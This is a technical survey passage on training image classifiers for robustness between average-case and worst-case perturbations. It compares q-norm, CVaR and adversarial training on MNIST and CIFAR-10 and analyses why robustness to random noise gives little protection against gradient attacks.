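The spatial changes involve only a few numbers, and random sampling does much better on them. For the standard network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gives 3.865 and path sampling gives 4.889. This comparison also favours path sampling more than it should, because Rice and colleagues used 500 random draws for the plain estimate but 10,000 evaluations of the loss for the path estimate (20 Metropolis steps at each of 500 exponents).

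The paper concludes that the sampler can capture the whole range from average to worst case, because 4.889 approaches the adversarial loss of 5.625. But that adversarial loss is the highest loss that the Metropolis sampler itself found. The two figures are close because the chain ended up near the worst transformation it had found, which need not be the worst there is. With so few parameters to search, the chain probably came close to the true worst case.

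Training on random perturbations also reduces the worst-case loss proportionally more for spatial changes than for pixel noise. Training on random spatial changes cut the highest loss found from 5.625 to 2.021, while training on random pixel noise cut the PGD loss from 18.142 to 14.240.

### Training on MNIST

Rice and colleagues returned to MNIST for the training experiment, with a radius of 0.3. They trained networks at q = 10, 100 and 1,000 with each estimator. Both estimators used 50 steps per image, either as 50 plain draws or as 25 path samples with 2 leapfrog steps each. The table gives the losses of the resulting networks, again estimated by path sampling, with PGD run for 100 steps.

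| Training on MNIST | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (plain draws, q = 1) | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| Plain draws, q = 10 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Plain draws, q = 100 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Plain draws, q = 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, q = 10 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
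| Path sampling, q = 100 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| Path sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
| Adversarial (50-step PGD) | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

All six networks trained at q = 10 or more have a lower loss than the noise-trained network in every column. Their losses under attack lie between those of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. In that sense, the experiment produced networks with robustness between the average and the worst case. With path sampling, a higher q gave a lower loss under attack.

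The path-sampling network trained at q = 1,000 has the lowest loss of the six in every column of the table, including q = 1. If q selected a robustness level, the network trained at q = 10 would have the lowest loss at q = 10, and likewise for the other values. Instead, training at q = 1,000 gives more robustness at q = 10 than training at q = 10 does. Within this family of networks, there is therefore no trade-off between levels and no reason to choose a middle setting.

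The trade-off reappears when adversarial training is included in the comparison. The network trained by path sampling at q = 1,000 has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 (0.024 against 0.039) and at q = 10 (0.045 against 0.048), though the difference at q = 10 is too small to support much of a conclusion. Its loss is higher at q = 100 (0.239 against 0.101) and also at q = 1,000 (0.684 against 0.187), which is the loss it was trained to minimise. Training on PGD examples, which ignores the q-norm, gives the lowest q-norm at q = 1,000 of all the methods in the table.

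The three rows for plain draws are nearly identical at q = 100 and q = 1,000 because the samples are small. With m = 50 draws, m^(1/q) is 1.04 at q = 100 and 1.004 at q = 1,000, so in both cases the network is effectively training on the worst of 50 random perturbations.

Path sampling at q = 1,000 is also closer to adversarial training than its derivation suggests. With 25 evenly spaced exponents, the second is already about 42, far above any exponent used when q = 10. From then on the sampler mostly climbs the loss, with some noise, so it is effectively a 50-step attack. The low losses in that row may come more from following the gradient than from the q-norm itself.

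Rice and colleagues observe that most networks trained by path sampling outperform those trained on plain draws at the same q. Path sampling is ahead in every column for networks trained at q = 1,000, and in the severe columns for those trained at q = 100. For networks trained at q = 10, it is ahead only in the q = 1,000 column, and its loss at q = 10 is 0.075, against 0.058 with plain draws.

One possible reason is the geometric mean. In the exact q-norm, a perturbation's influence on the weight update grows with its loss, in proportion to ℓ^(q−1). But if training treats the path samples as fixed data, as PGD training does with its perturbed images, differentiating a geometric mean gives each sample an influence proportional to 1/ℓ. A sample with a loss of 0.1 then counts 50 times as much as one with a loss of 5. In the running example at q = 10, the 12 mild samples out of 100 would have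 87% of the influence, whereas the exact q-norm would give mild perturbations almost none.

The exact gradient requires samples from only the last and sharpest distribution, because the earlier distributions also depend on the weights. Raising q may reduce the distortion, since fewer of the samples then come from mild distributions. This is only a conjecture, but it would fit the pattern in the table.

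All these figures are average losses, which don't determine accuracy. An average loss of 1.646 under attack could mean that the network gives the correct digit a probability of about 19% on every image, or that it is right on most images and badly wrong on the others.

### Beyond MNIST

Rice and colleagues also tried to train on CIFAR-10, but found it much harder because a reasonable estimate needed so many samples. Their evaluations on CIFAR-10 took 500 leapfrog steps per image, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues used attacks of seven steps. The step size and momentum variance of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also need careful tuning. Rice and colleagues still thought training for levels between the two extremes was promising, but left open how best to estimate the integral during training.

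In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later used the q-norm to evaluate a trained ResNet-18 on three image datasets and compared it with their own measure. Their measure does not assume that the distribution of perturbations is known. They search a family of distributions, in practice mixtures of Gaussians, for the one under which the network is correct least often. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 0.76 on this measure, while its q-norm, divided by what they call the standard loss, rose from 0.18 at q = 1 to 0.91 at q = 1,000. They conclude that their measure is not just another intermediate level of severity.

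That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because one is an accuracy, where higher is better, and the other is a loss, where lower is better. The q-norm figures are also odd, because if the standard loss is the loss on unperturbed images, random noise reduced it by more than four fifths.

Wang and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that the q-norm keeps the distribution of perturbations fixed, while their measure allows for uncertainty about it. The two measures differ in purpose, but they differ less mathematically, because the q-norm also corresponds to an adversary who chooses how to weight the perturbations, under a limit on how concentrated the weights can be. Wang and colleagues instead restrict the adversary to a family of distributions, and they prove that their measure lies between worst-case accuracy and PR for any distribution in the family.

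Robey and colleagues wrote a year later that the q-norm cannot be efficiently computed during training. That is fair for an accurate value at large q, but a training objective can be useful without being computed accurately. PGD is useful even though it finds only approximate maxima, and on MNIST even 50 plain random draws brought a clear gain over noise training. The more serious problem is that the networks trained at different values of q were not the best performers at those values. Robey and colleagues concluded that a different objective was needed and chose the average loss over the worst few per cent of perturbations, which is easier to estimate from random draws.

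## Can a network be trained on the worst few per cent of random perturbations?

Robey and colleagues wanted a network to be right on most random perturbations of an image, for example 99%, and to ignore the rest. This meant lowering the quantile loss, which is the highest loss left after discarding the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. They found the quantile loss too hard to train on, so they instead minimised the average loss over that worst fraction, known as CVaR. Their networks kept nearly all their clean accuracy and did well under random noise. The same method gave quite different results in a later benchmark.

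### Why not train on the quantile itself?

Suppose we draw ten random perturbations of an image, and the network's losses on them are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.7 and 3.2. The average is 0.75. At ρ = 20%, the quantile loss is the highest value that remains after discarding the top two, which is 0.8.

That figure is the loss on a single draw, so its gradient comes from that draw alone. If a weight update reduces the 0.8 to 0.4, the quantile loss falls only to 0.5, and a different perturbation now determines it. Ten fresh draws would change it again. The gradient is therefore noisy and uses only a tenth of the available information. Scoring answers as right or wrong is worse, because the quantile loss is then either 0 or 1 and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

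CVaR averages the two highest losses, which gives (1.7 + 3.2)/2 = 2.45. Every draw in the tail contributes to its gradient. CVaR is also never lower than the quantile loss, which is the quantity Robey and colleagues care about, so lowering CVaR lowers an upper bound on that loss.

But CVaR depends entirely on how bad the worst 20% are. This fits poorly with the original motivation, that adversarial training gives too much weight to rare events.

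Robey and colleagues stress that CVaR is easy to compute. For a fixed network, they only have to find the threshold α where the worst share begins, which is a convex problem in one variable. Adversarial training has to search for the worst perturbation among many local maxima. The comparison is a little unfair, because finding α only ranks perturbations that have already been sampled. Using CVaR also doesn't make the search over the network's weights any easier.

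### One update with ten losses

The training algorithm alternates between the threshold and the weights:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image in the batch and compute the losses.
2. CVaR is the lowest value of α + (1/ρ) × average of max(ℓ − α, 0). For each image, compute the gradient of this expression with respect to α, which is 1 − (number of losses at or above α)/(ρM). It is zero when exactly a share ρ of the losses lies above the threshold.
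3. Move α against this gradient. Repeat the first three steps T times, with new draws each time.
4. Change the weights to lower the average of max(ℓ − α, 0)/ρ. Losses below α have no influence.

Robey and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the number of draws, M, and the number of threshold steps, T. More draws gave more robustness, so they set M to 20. They saw little benefit from more than ten threshold steps. They used a step size of 1 for α.

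The example below shows how the threshold moves for the ten losses above, with ρ = 20% and α starting at 0. It reuses the same ten draws at every step to keep the arithmetic short.

| Step | α | Losses at or above α | Gradient | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |

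At α = 1.5, only the losses of 1.7 and 3.2 exceed the threshold. Each gets a weight of 1/(ρM) = 1/2 in the update, and the other eight get none. Noise training on the same draws would give each of the ten a weight of 1/10.

A misplaced threshold changes the update substantially. If the algorithm had stopped after the first step, at α = 4, this image would have contributed nothing. At α = 0.25, six losses would have counted, each with a weight of 1/2, giving the image three times its proper influence.

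This becomes a problem when ρ is small. With 20 draws and ρ = 5%, a threshold that starts below all the losses jumps by 19 in its first step. It then falls by 1 per step, so after ten steps it is still about 9 above where it started, and few losses are that high. At ρ = 1% the first jump is 99. The published algorithm omits the starting value of α, and the working code may scale the steps differently. But coarse threshold steps could well cause the instability that Robey and colleagues suspected at small ρ.

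A better step size would not remove the other difficulty: the worst 5% of twenty draws is only one draw. For any ρ of 5% or less, the CVaR of a single set of twenty losses is the highest of the twenty, so lowering ρ further does not change it.

At the other end, the search for the best ρ included values above 1. With such a value, α in the published algorithm falls at every step until all the losses lie above it. Every draw then gets the same weight, and the method becomes noise training with 20 draws per image and a smaller step. Robey and colleagues don't state which value they used for each table, but larger ones tended to score better. If cross-validation selected a value above 1, the "CVaR" results are for noise training.

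### Is it ρ or 1 − ρ?

The paper, including its algorithm, describes the same tail in two ways. In the definition of the quantile loss, ρ is the share of perturbations to discard, while the CVaR subscript is the share that lies below the tail. CVaR with subscript 0 is therefore the plain average, and CVaR with subscript 1 is the essential supremum.

| Where it appears | Notation in the paper | Value for the worst 5% |
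|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss | ρ-essential supremum | ρ = 0.05 |
| CVaR as a training objective | Subscript 1 − ρ | Subscript 0.95 |
| Training algorithm | Division by ρM | ρ = 0.05 |
| Test | ProbAcc(ρ) | ρ = 0.05 |

The general formula for CVaR therefore divides by 1 − ρ and the algorithm divides by ρ, and both are correct. However, the paper mistakenly equates the quantile loss with the inverse of the cumulative distribution at ρ, which at ρ = 0.05 is a value that 95% of the losses exceed. It should be the inverse at 1 − ρ. The algorithm doesn't use this equation, so the error is harmless.

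The ρ in training and the ρ in ProbAcc are also chosen separately. Robey and colleagues tested each network at tolerances of 10%, 5% and 1%, whatever ρ it was trained with.

### Results on three datasets

For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 115 passes through the data, with uniform perturbations up to 8/255. They tested each network on 100 random perturbations per image and under a PGD attack. The table leaves out three further variants of adversarial training and the FGSM-trained network. All figures are percentages.

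| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Random noise | PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Noise | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 84.42 | 82.11 | 76.46 |
| q-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 77.96 | 74.76 |
| Adversarial (10-step PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
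| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

The CVaR-trained network has the best ProbAcc at all three tolerances, and its clean accuracy is only about half a percentage point lower. Random noise hardly affects it, but its accuracy under attack is 0.71%, compared with 1.25% for the standard network. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by ten points but gives 47.07% accuracy under the same attack. On these figures, CVaR training produced a better average-case network but showed no sign of making it robust to an attacker.

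Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over every baseline in ProbAcc(0.01), but the lead over the best baseline, an adversarial training method called DALE that scored 82.90%, is 5.65 points. They also write that the lead grows as the tolerance gets stricter. This is true against standard training, where the lead grows from 5.10 points at a 10% tolerance to 9.38 at 1%. Against PGD training, it shrinks from 8.27 points to 6.23, because the adversarially trained network loses less than one point between the two tolerances. Adversarial training would presumably score higher at a strict enough tolerance.

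The two other intermediate methods did poorly here. The network trained on the q-norm lost nine points of clean accuracy and had the lowest ProbAcc in the table. Estimating the q-norm well on CIFAR-10 takes very many samples, so the estimator may be to blame rather than the objective. The tilted network did worse under random noise than the standard network, which is strange because its loss is supposed to emphasise bad perturbations. Robey and colleagues' formula suggests that they tilted the loss across perturbations, but they list the method among the variants of standard training, so they may have tilted it across images, as Li and colleagues originally did.

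The noise-trained network's result is the most puzzling. It was trained throughout on random perturbations up to 8/255, yet it did no better on such perturbations than the network trained without any.

The gains were smaller on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. CVaR training reached 95.00% clean accuracy and 91.74% ProbAcc(0.01), against 94.44% and 89.42% for standard training, and its accuracy under PGD was 3.11%. On MNIST, the CVaR-trained network scored 98.54% on ProbAcc(0.01) and the PGD-trained one 98.34%, a difference too small to mean much with 10,000 test images. There is little reason to prefer CVaR on MNIST, because the PGD-trained network lost only 0.16 points of clean accuracy and scored 94.45% under attack, against 26.03% for CVaR.

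### Does a smaller ρ bring worst-case robustness?

Each table contains just one CVaR-trained network, so these results don't show that ρ can set a robustness level between the average and the worst case. To test this, Robey and colleagues trained networks with different values of ρ. As ρ fell, accuracy under PGD rose and clean accuracy fell. They concluded that their method bridges the average and the worst case.

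That conclusion relies on PGD to measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues later included CVaR training in *PRBench* and tested it with several attacks, again on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 20 draws per image.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | CVaR-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.79% | 50.86% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 33.45% | 49.46% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 0% | 49.18% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 46.34% |

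The Carlini–Wagner attack broke the CVaR-trained network on every test image, so the network is not a good example of intermediate robustness. It looks nearly as robust as the adversarially trained network when tested with only the 10-step attack, and its clean accuracy is six points higher (89.91% against 83.83%).

PGD therefore missed many of the damaging perturbations. It follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which can fail to lead to them for at least two reasons.

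The loss can be too flat, which is the rounding problem Croce and Hein found in very confident networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this by reducing the gap between the network's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other. The gradient of this gap doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident, so the attack can continue until another label has the highest score.

The loss can also be too bumpy for PGD. Each step moves each pixel by a fixed amount, and if the slope changes direction over a shorter distance, the step may not increase the loss. More steps then help, but slowly. The drop from 41.79% to 33.45% when the number of steps doubled suggests that PGD was still far from converging. The PGD-trained network lost only 1.4 points over the same extra steps.

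These figures don't show which of the two happened, or whether something else did. It is also unclear why training on random draws would produce such a surface, though nothing in the training discourages it, because the training never tests the network in the directions an attacker would take. Zhang and colleagues also report near-zero accuracy under strong attacks for methods of this type on their other datasets and architectures, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

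The sweep over ρ therefore shows a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, but accuracy under PGD may have little to do with robustness. Zhang and colleagues don't give the ρ they used, but their network has lower clean accuracy and much higher PGD accuracy than the one in the original table, so it looks like a network from the small-ρ end of the sweep. If so, the Carlini–Wagner attack brings accuracy to zero at that end. Running AutoAttack on the original series of networks would settle whether their PGD accuracy reflects robustness, and would take fairly little compute.

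The small sample is another reason to doubt that the algorithm connects the average and the worst case. Robey and colleagues describe it as guaranteed to interpolate between the two. That is true of exact CVaR, which approaches the essential supremum as ρ goes to zero, but the algorithm uses only twenty random draws. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, even 500 draws per image gave losses far below those PGD found. Making ρ smaller can't fix this, because the network learns only from perturbations in the sample.

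DALE, the baseline mentioned above, makes a useful contrast because it looks for damaging perturbations by following the gradient with some added noise. It minimises the loss on them while holding the clean loss under a chosen limit. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports a sweep over that limit for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. (He calls the limit ρ as well, but it is not a share of perturbations.)

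| Limit on the clean loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.3 | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

These figures also come from PGD attacks and need the same check, but they are more believable as progress towards worst-case robustness because DALE trains on the kind of perturbation that PGD uses.

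### Would plain noise training do as well?

The benchmark is also relevant to the claim that CVaR training is the best way to withstand random noise. The two studies compute ProbAcc over different sets of images, so the table shows the benchmark's figures multiplied by clean accuracy to make them roughly comparable.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ProbAcc(0.01), Robey and colleagues | ProbAcc(0.01), Zhang and colleagues, converted |
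|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.17% | about 85.2% |
| Noise | 79.19% | about 89.4% |
| CVaR | 88.55% | about 83.2% |

The order is different in the benchmark, where noise training with a single draw per image comes first and CVaR training falls below even standard training. Without the conversion, CVaR beats standard training, by 92.56% to 89.82%, but noise training is still ahead at 94.9%. Noise training also stays ahead of CVaR on random perturbations larger than those in training, with a PR of 70.48% against 68.27% at a radius of 0.12, four times the training radius. CVaR training took about twenty times as long per pass through the data.

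Some of the disagreement may again come from ρ. The original CVaR score of 88.55% is close to the benchmark's 89.4% for noise training, as we would expect if Robey and colleagues had used a large ρ, where the two methods nearly coincide. But ρ does not explain the six-point difference between the results for standard training, or why noise training had no effect in one study and a large effect in the other. Without repeated runs at stated values of ρ, the original claim that CVaR has a clear advantage over noise training looks weak.

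In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021) defined robustness as the average loss over random perturbations and trained on it directly, with one uniform draw per image. Zhang and colleagues report that this noise training raised PR and narrowed the gap between PR on the training images and PR on new ones. The gap was also narrower in the benchmark, at 4.83 points for noise training against 6.24 for standard training, though CVaR's was smaller still at 3.9. Networks trained on Gaussian noise had higher PR under uniform noise than networks trained on uniform noise, with 99.41% against 99.12% at a radius of 0.03 and 85.32% against 70.48% at 0.12.

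*PRASS* (Tianle Zhang and co-authors, 2024) puts more weight on the worst draws by replacing CVaR with entropic value at risk. Training otherwise works the same way, using random samples. In the example with ten losses, at ρ = 20%, CVaR divides the influence equally between the losses of 1.7 and 3.2. Entropic value at risk gives about 84% of the influence to the highest loss, 8% to the next and 8% to the other eight together, and its value is 2.87, compared with 2.45 for CVaR. Every draw keeps some influence, so there is no threshold that could be set in the wrong place.

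The *PRBench* comparison groups entropic value at risk with CVaR and gives no separate CIFAR-10 result for it, so whether networks trained with it withstand a Carlini–Wagner attack is an open question. It shares CVaR's limit on sample size, because with twenty draws and a ρ of 5% or less, both equal the highest of the twenty losses.

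## Why does robustness to almost all perturbations cost so little accuracy and protect so little against attack?

Robey and colleagues used CVaR to train a CIFAR-10 network to withstand random perturbations. The network lost about half a percentage point of clean accuracy, and an attack still succeeded on more than 99% of images. High-dimensional geometry explains much of both results. An image has thousands of pixel values, and a random change spreads over all of them, so very little of it points in the direction that would change the label. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of random changes by keeping the image only a small distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. Keeping that distance reduces accuracy only slightly, but an attacker can easily cross it.

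### Random and worst-case changes to a linear score

A linear classifier computes a score, the weighted sum of the pixel values, and predicts one of two labels from its sign. Suppose a perturbation can have any direction and a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of at most ε. The worst perturbation is parallel to the weight vector w and changes the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction changes the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so a typical random perturbation changes the score by about 1.8% as much as the worst one.

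If an image lies at distance r from the decision boundary, the shortest successful attack has length r, but random noise of length 10r crosses the boundary only about once in 70 million draws.

Most of the experiments described so far limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. The worst perturbation then changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. If all the weights have the same size, the standard deviation of the score under uniform noise is 1/√(3d) of the worst-case change, or 1/96 for CIFAR-10. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the ratio is 1/√3, or about 58%. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations is therefore large only for classifiers that combine evidence from many pixels.

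### An attacker with a few random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker between these extremes. The attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation that combines only m randomly chosen directions in pixel space. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an unrestricted attack. They call the cases in between semi-random noise.

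Against a linear classifier, the attacker can use only the part of w that lies within the m directions, whose length is about √(m/d) × ‖w‖. The shortest successful perturbation is therefore about √(d/m) times as long as in an unrestricted attack. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 31 directions, 1% of the total, needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, and an attacker with a quarter of the directions needs one twice as long.

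The theorem shows that, for ten classes and m = 250, the length is between 0.85 and 1.22 times the predicted value with a probability of at least 97.8%. The range is far wider for a single direction, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

The number m could also define a level of robustness. Unlike a share of random perturbations, it covers the range from the average case to the worst case evenly enough to be useful, and a gradient attack can stay within the chosen directions by discarding the part of the gradient outside them. Fawzi and colleagues used m only to analyse networks that were already trained.

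### What being right on 99% of perturbations requires

The perturbations of an image with length up to ε form a ball around it. A flat decision boundary cuts a cap off this ball, and the perturbations in the cap are the ones that cause an error. Let v be the distance from the centre of the ball to a plane that cuts off a share ρ of its volume. The image passes the test at tolerance ρ if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least v away from it.

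For a linear classifier, being right on all but a share ρ of perturbations within radius ε is therefore the same as being right on every perturbation within the smaller radius v. For a general network, allowing errors on a share ρ of perturbations can have very different effects from shrinking the radius.

Robey and colleagues analyse this case in a simple model. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The most accurate classifier on unperturbed data is

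sign( x·μ − q/2 )

where q is the logarithm of the second class's frequency divided by the first's. Their Proposition 4.1 says that, if ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the best linear classifier at tolerance ρ is

sign( x·μ × (1 − v/‖μ‖) − q/2 )

This is the classifier we would choose if each centre had moved a distance v towards the other. At ρ = 1/2, v is zero and the formula gives the most accurate classifier on unperturbed data. At ρ = 0, v equals ε and it gives the best one against an attack.

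When d is large, v is approximately ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. At ρ = 1%, the quantile is 2.33. The table gives v for d = 3,072, using exact cap volumes where the approximation fails. The last column shows the share of images that fail the test when the two classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1.

| Share of perturbations that may fail | v | Images that fail |
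|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.030ε | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.042ε | 2.5% |
| One in a million | 0.086ε | 2.8% |
| One in 70 million | 0.10ε | 2.9% |
| 2 × 10^−45 | 0.25ε | 4.0% |
| 10^−194 | 0.50ε | 6.7% |
| None | ε | 15.9% |

A tolerance of 1% protects against attacks up to about 4% of the nominal radius. To protect against attacks up to half that radius, the tolerance has to be about 10^−194.

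No feasible number of random draws is enough to determine whether a classifier meets such a tolerance. The worst of a trillion draws typically gets about 13% of the way from the average case to the worst case. Random draws therefore provide almost no information about the upper part of the scale to methods that learn only from them, including CVaR training, which uses twenty draws per image. Methods that follow the gradient do not have this limit, and for a linear classifier, one gradient gives the worst case exactly.

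Robey and colleagues measure the accuracy lost to robustness as the lowest possible error at tolerance ρ minus the lowest possible clean error. For any fixed ρ above zero, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows, while at ρ = 0 it does not shrink. They find the same pattern for linear regression. They call this a phase transition at ρ = 0, but for images of any given size the change is gradual, as the table shows.

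The result also depends on keeping the total length ε fixed as images get larger. If instead each pixel may change by a fixed amount, the standard deviation of uniform noise along any given direction does not depend on image size, while the worst-case change can grow with √d. The noise then has a small effect compared with the worst case, but the effect does not vanish.

The difference they calculate also isn't a loss of clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the formula gives the same classifier at every ρ, so clean error is 2.3% in every row of the table. If one class makes up 90% of the data, the most accurate classifier has a clean error of 1.2%. The formula's classifier has nearly the same error at ρ = 1%, and 1.9% at ρ = 0. Even full worst-case robustness lowers clean accuracy by less than a percentage point in this model, so the model cannot explain the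 ten-point loss from adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### Do deep networks behave like linear classifiers?

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, and curvature can let much smaller random noise cause an error. Suppose the region with the correct label is a ball of radius R, and the image is a small distance r inside its surface. A random step is almost at right angles to the shortest way out, but it leaves the ball once its length reaches about √(2Rr). In d dimensions, random noise needs a length of about √d × r to cross a flat boundary. Curvature therefore matters once R falls below about d × r/2, which for CIFAR-10 is 1,536 times the distance to the boundary. If the wrong region bulges towards the image instead, random noise is less likely to reach it than if the boundary were flat.

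Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule approximately holds for smooth boundaries that are flat enough. Their proof requires a ball of radius at least 5(d/m) × r, where r is the distance from the image to the boundary, to fit against the boundary on either side at every point. When m is 1% of d, the radius must be at least 500r.

They tested the rule on LeNet, a small early network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks with ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. For 1,000 images per network, they measured the shortest perturbation their attack found within random subspaces. When m was between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The ratio varied more for individual images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 on MNIST. In a separate demonstration, they let the attacker combine only faint copies of the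 words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave the attacker about one direction for every 228 pixel values. The network labelled the resulting image "pineapple", although it looked identical to the original.

So the linear calculation is a good guide to how those networks respond to perturbations. But Fawzi and colleagues judged the curvature from two-dimensional slices instead of measuring it. They also didn't report results for networks trained on noise or on attacks, and either kind of training might change the shape of the boundary.

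The linear model shows that being right on 99% of perturbations is a weak requirement, so training a network only to meet it does not push the network to be any more robust. A network that meets it is not necessarily fragile, since an adversarially trained network can meet it too. But a deep network can be less robust than the linear model suggests, because a thin spike of the wrong region can come right up to an image while taking up far less than 1% of the ball. The distance v is then no longer guaranteed.

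### Does worst-case robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which robustness to worst-case perturbations lowers accuracy. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

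With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, a classifier that adds them all up is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.108, can reverse each weak feature's average by subtracting 0.108 when the label is +1 and adding it when the label is −1. The classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

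In this model, the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so any classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the sum of these features, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. A classifier can therefore have 99.9% clean accuracy and be almost unaffected by noise.

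*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Hongyang Zhang et al., 2019) gives an example with a single feature, in which a line is divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips is always right on clean data and always wrong under an attack of size ε. One that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time in both cases. Here, even robustness to random perturbations requires a large loss of accuracy, because a uniform draw of up to ε lands in a strip with the wrong label half the time. The other examples lose little accuracy when made robust to noise because they have thousands of dimensions.

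Researchers disagree about whether real images resemble either model. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard datasets are further apart than twice the usual attack radius. A classifier that labels each point by the nearest image in the dataset would then be right on all of those images, and no attack within the radius could change its answers on them. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

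Their finding rules out the strips as a model of these datasets and conflicts with Tsipras and colleagues' model of overlapping weak features. But it shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists for images whose labels we already know. Labeling new photographs by their nearest known image works badly, and a network has to learn its boundary from a limited number of examples. Present methods are known to lose accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for natural images.

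### The strip beside the boundary

*It begins with a boundary* connects the trade-off with the relaxed definitions. For problems with two classes, it splits the error under attack into two parts:

adversarial error = clean error + share of data classified correctly but within ε of the boundary

The second part roughly measures the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies nearby. Adversarial training has to keep data out of a strip of width ε on each side of the boundary, which may cause some extra clean errors.

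With a tolerance of ρ, the second part becomes the share of correctly classified data for which more than ρ of the perturbations cause an error. If the boundary is flat, this is the share within a distance v of the boundary. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 1%, this strip is about 4% as wide as the one in adversarial training. The narrower strip usually contains much less data, so keeping data out of it requires fewer errors on clean inputs, but an attacker needs only a small perturbation to cross it.

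The original definition of Robey and colleagues does not divide this way. It can give a misclassified image zero loss if nearly all perturbations of it are classified correctly, so a classifier could misclassify every training image and still have zero loss, provided each error was confined to a tiny region containing the image. The paper corrects this by taking the larger of the clean loss and the quantile loss for each image, so that a misclassified image always counts as an error.

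The correction also changes the loss when ρ is large. When answers are only right or wrong, the CVaR loss is p/ρ, capped at 1, where p is the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. The paper lets ρ grow beyond 1, which shrinks the original loss towards zero for every classifier and leaves training with nothing to minimize. The corrected loss instead approaches the clean error, so it connects standard training with adversarial training.

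As ρ goes to zero, the lowest achievable value of either version approaches the lowest achievable adversarial error. A classifier that achieves this lowest value may still be fragile. In one of the paper's examples, the data lies at three points on a line. A and B share a label and hold 40% and 20% of the data, and C has the other label and holds 40%. B lies within ε of A, and the ε-neighbourhoods of B and C overlap, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 20%.

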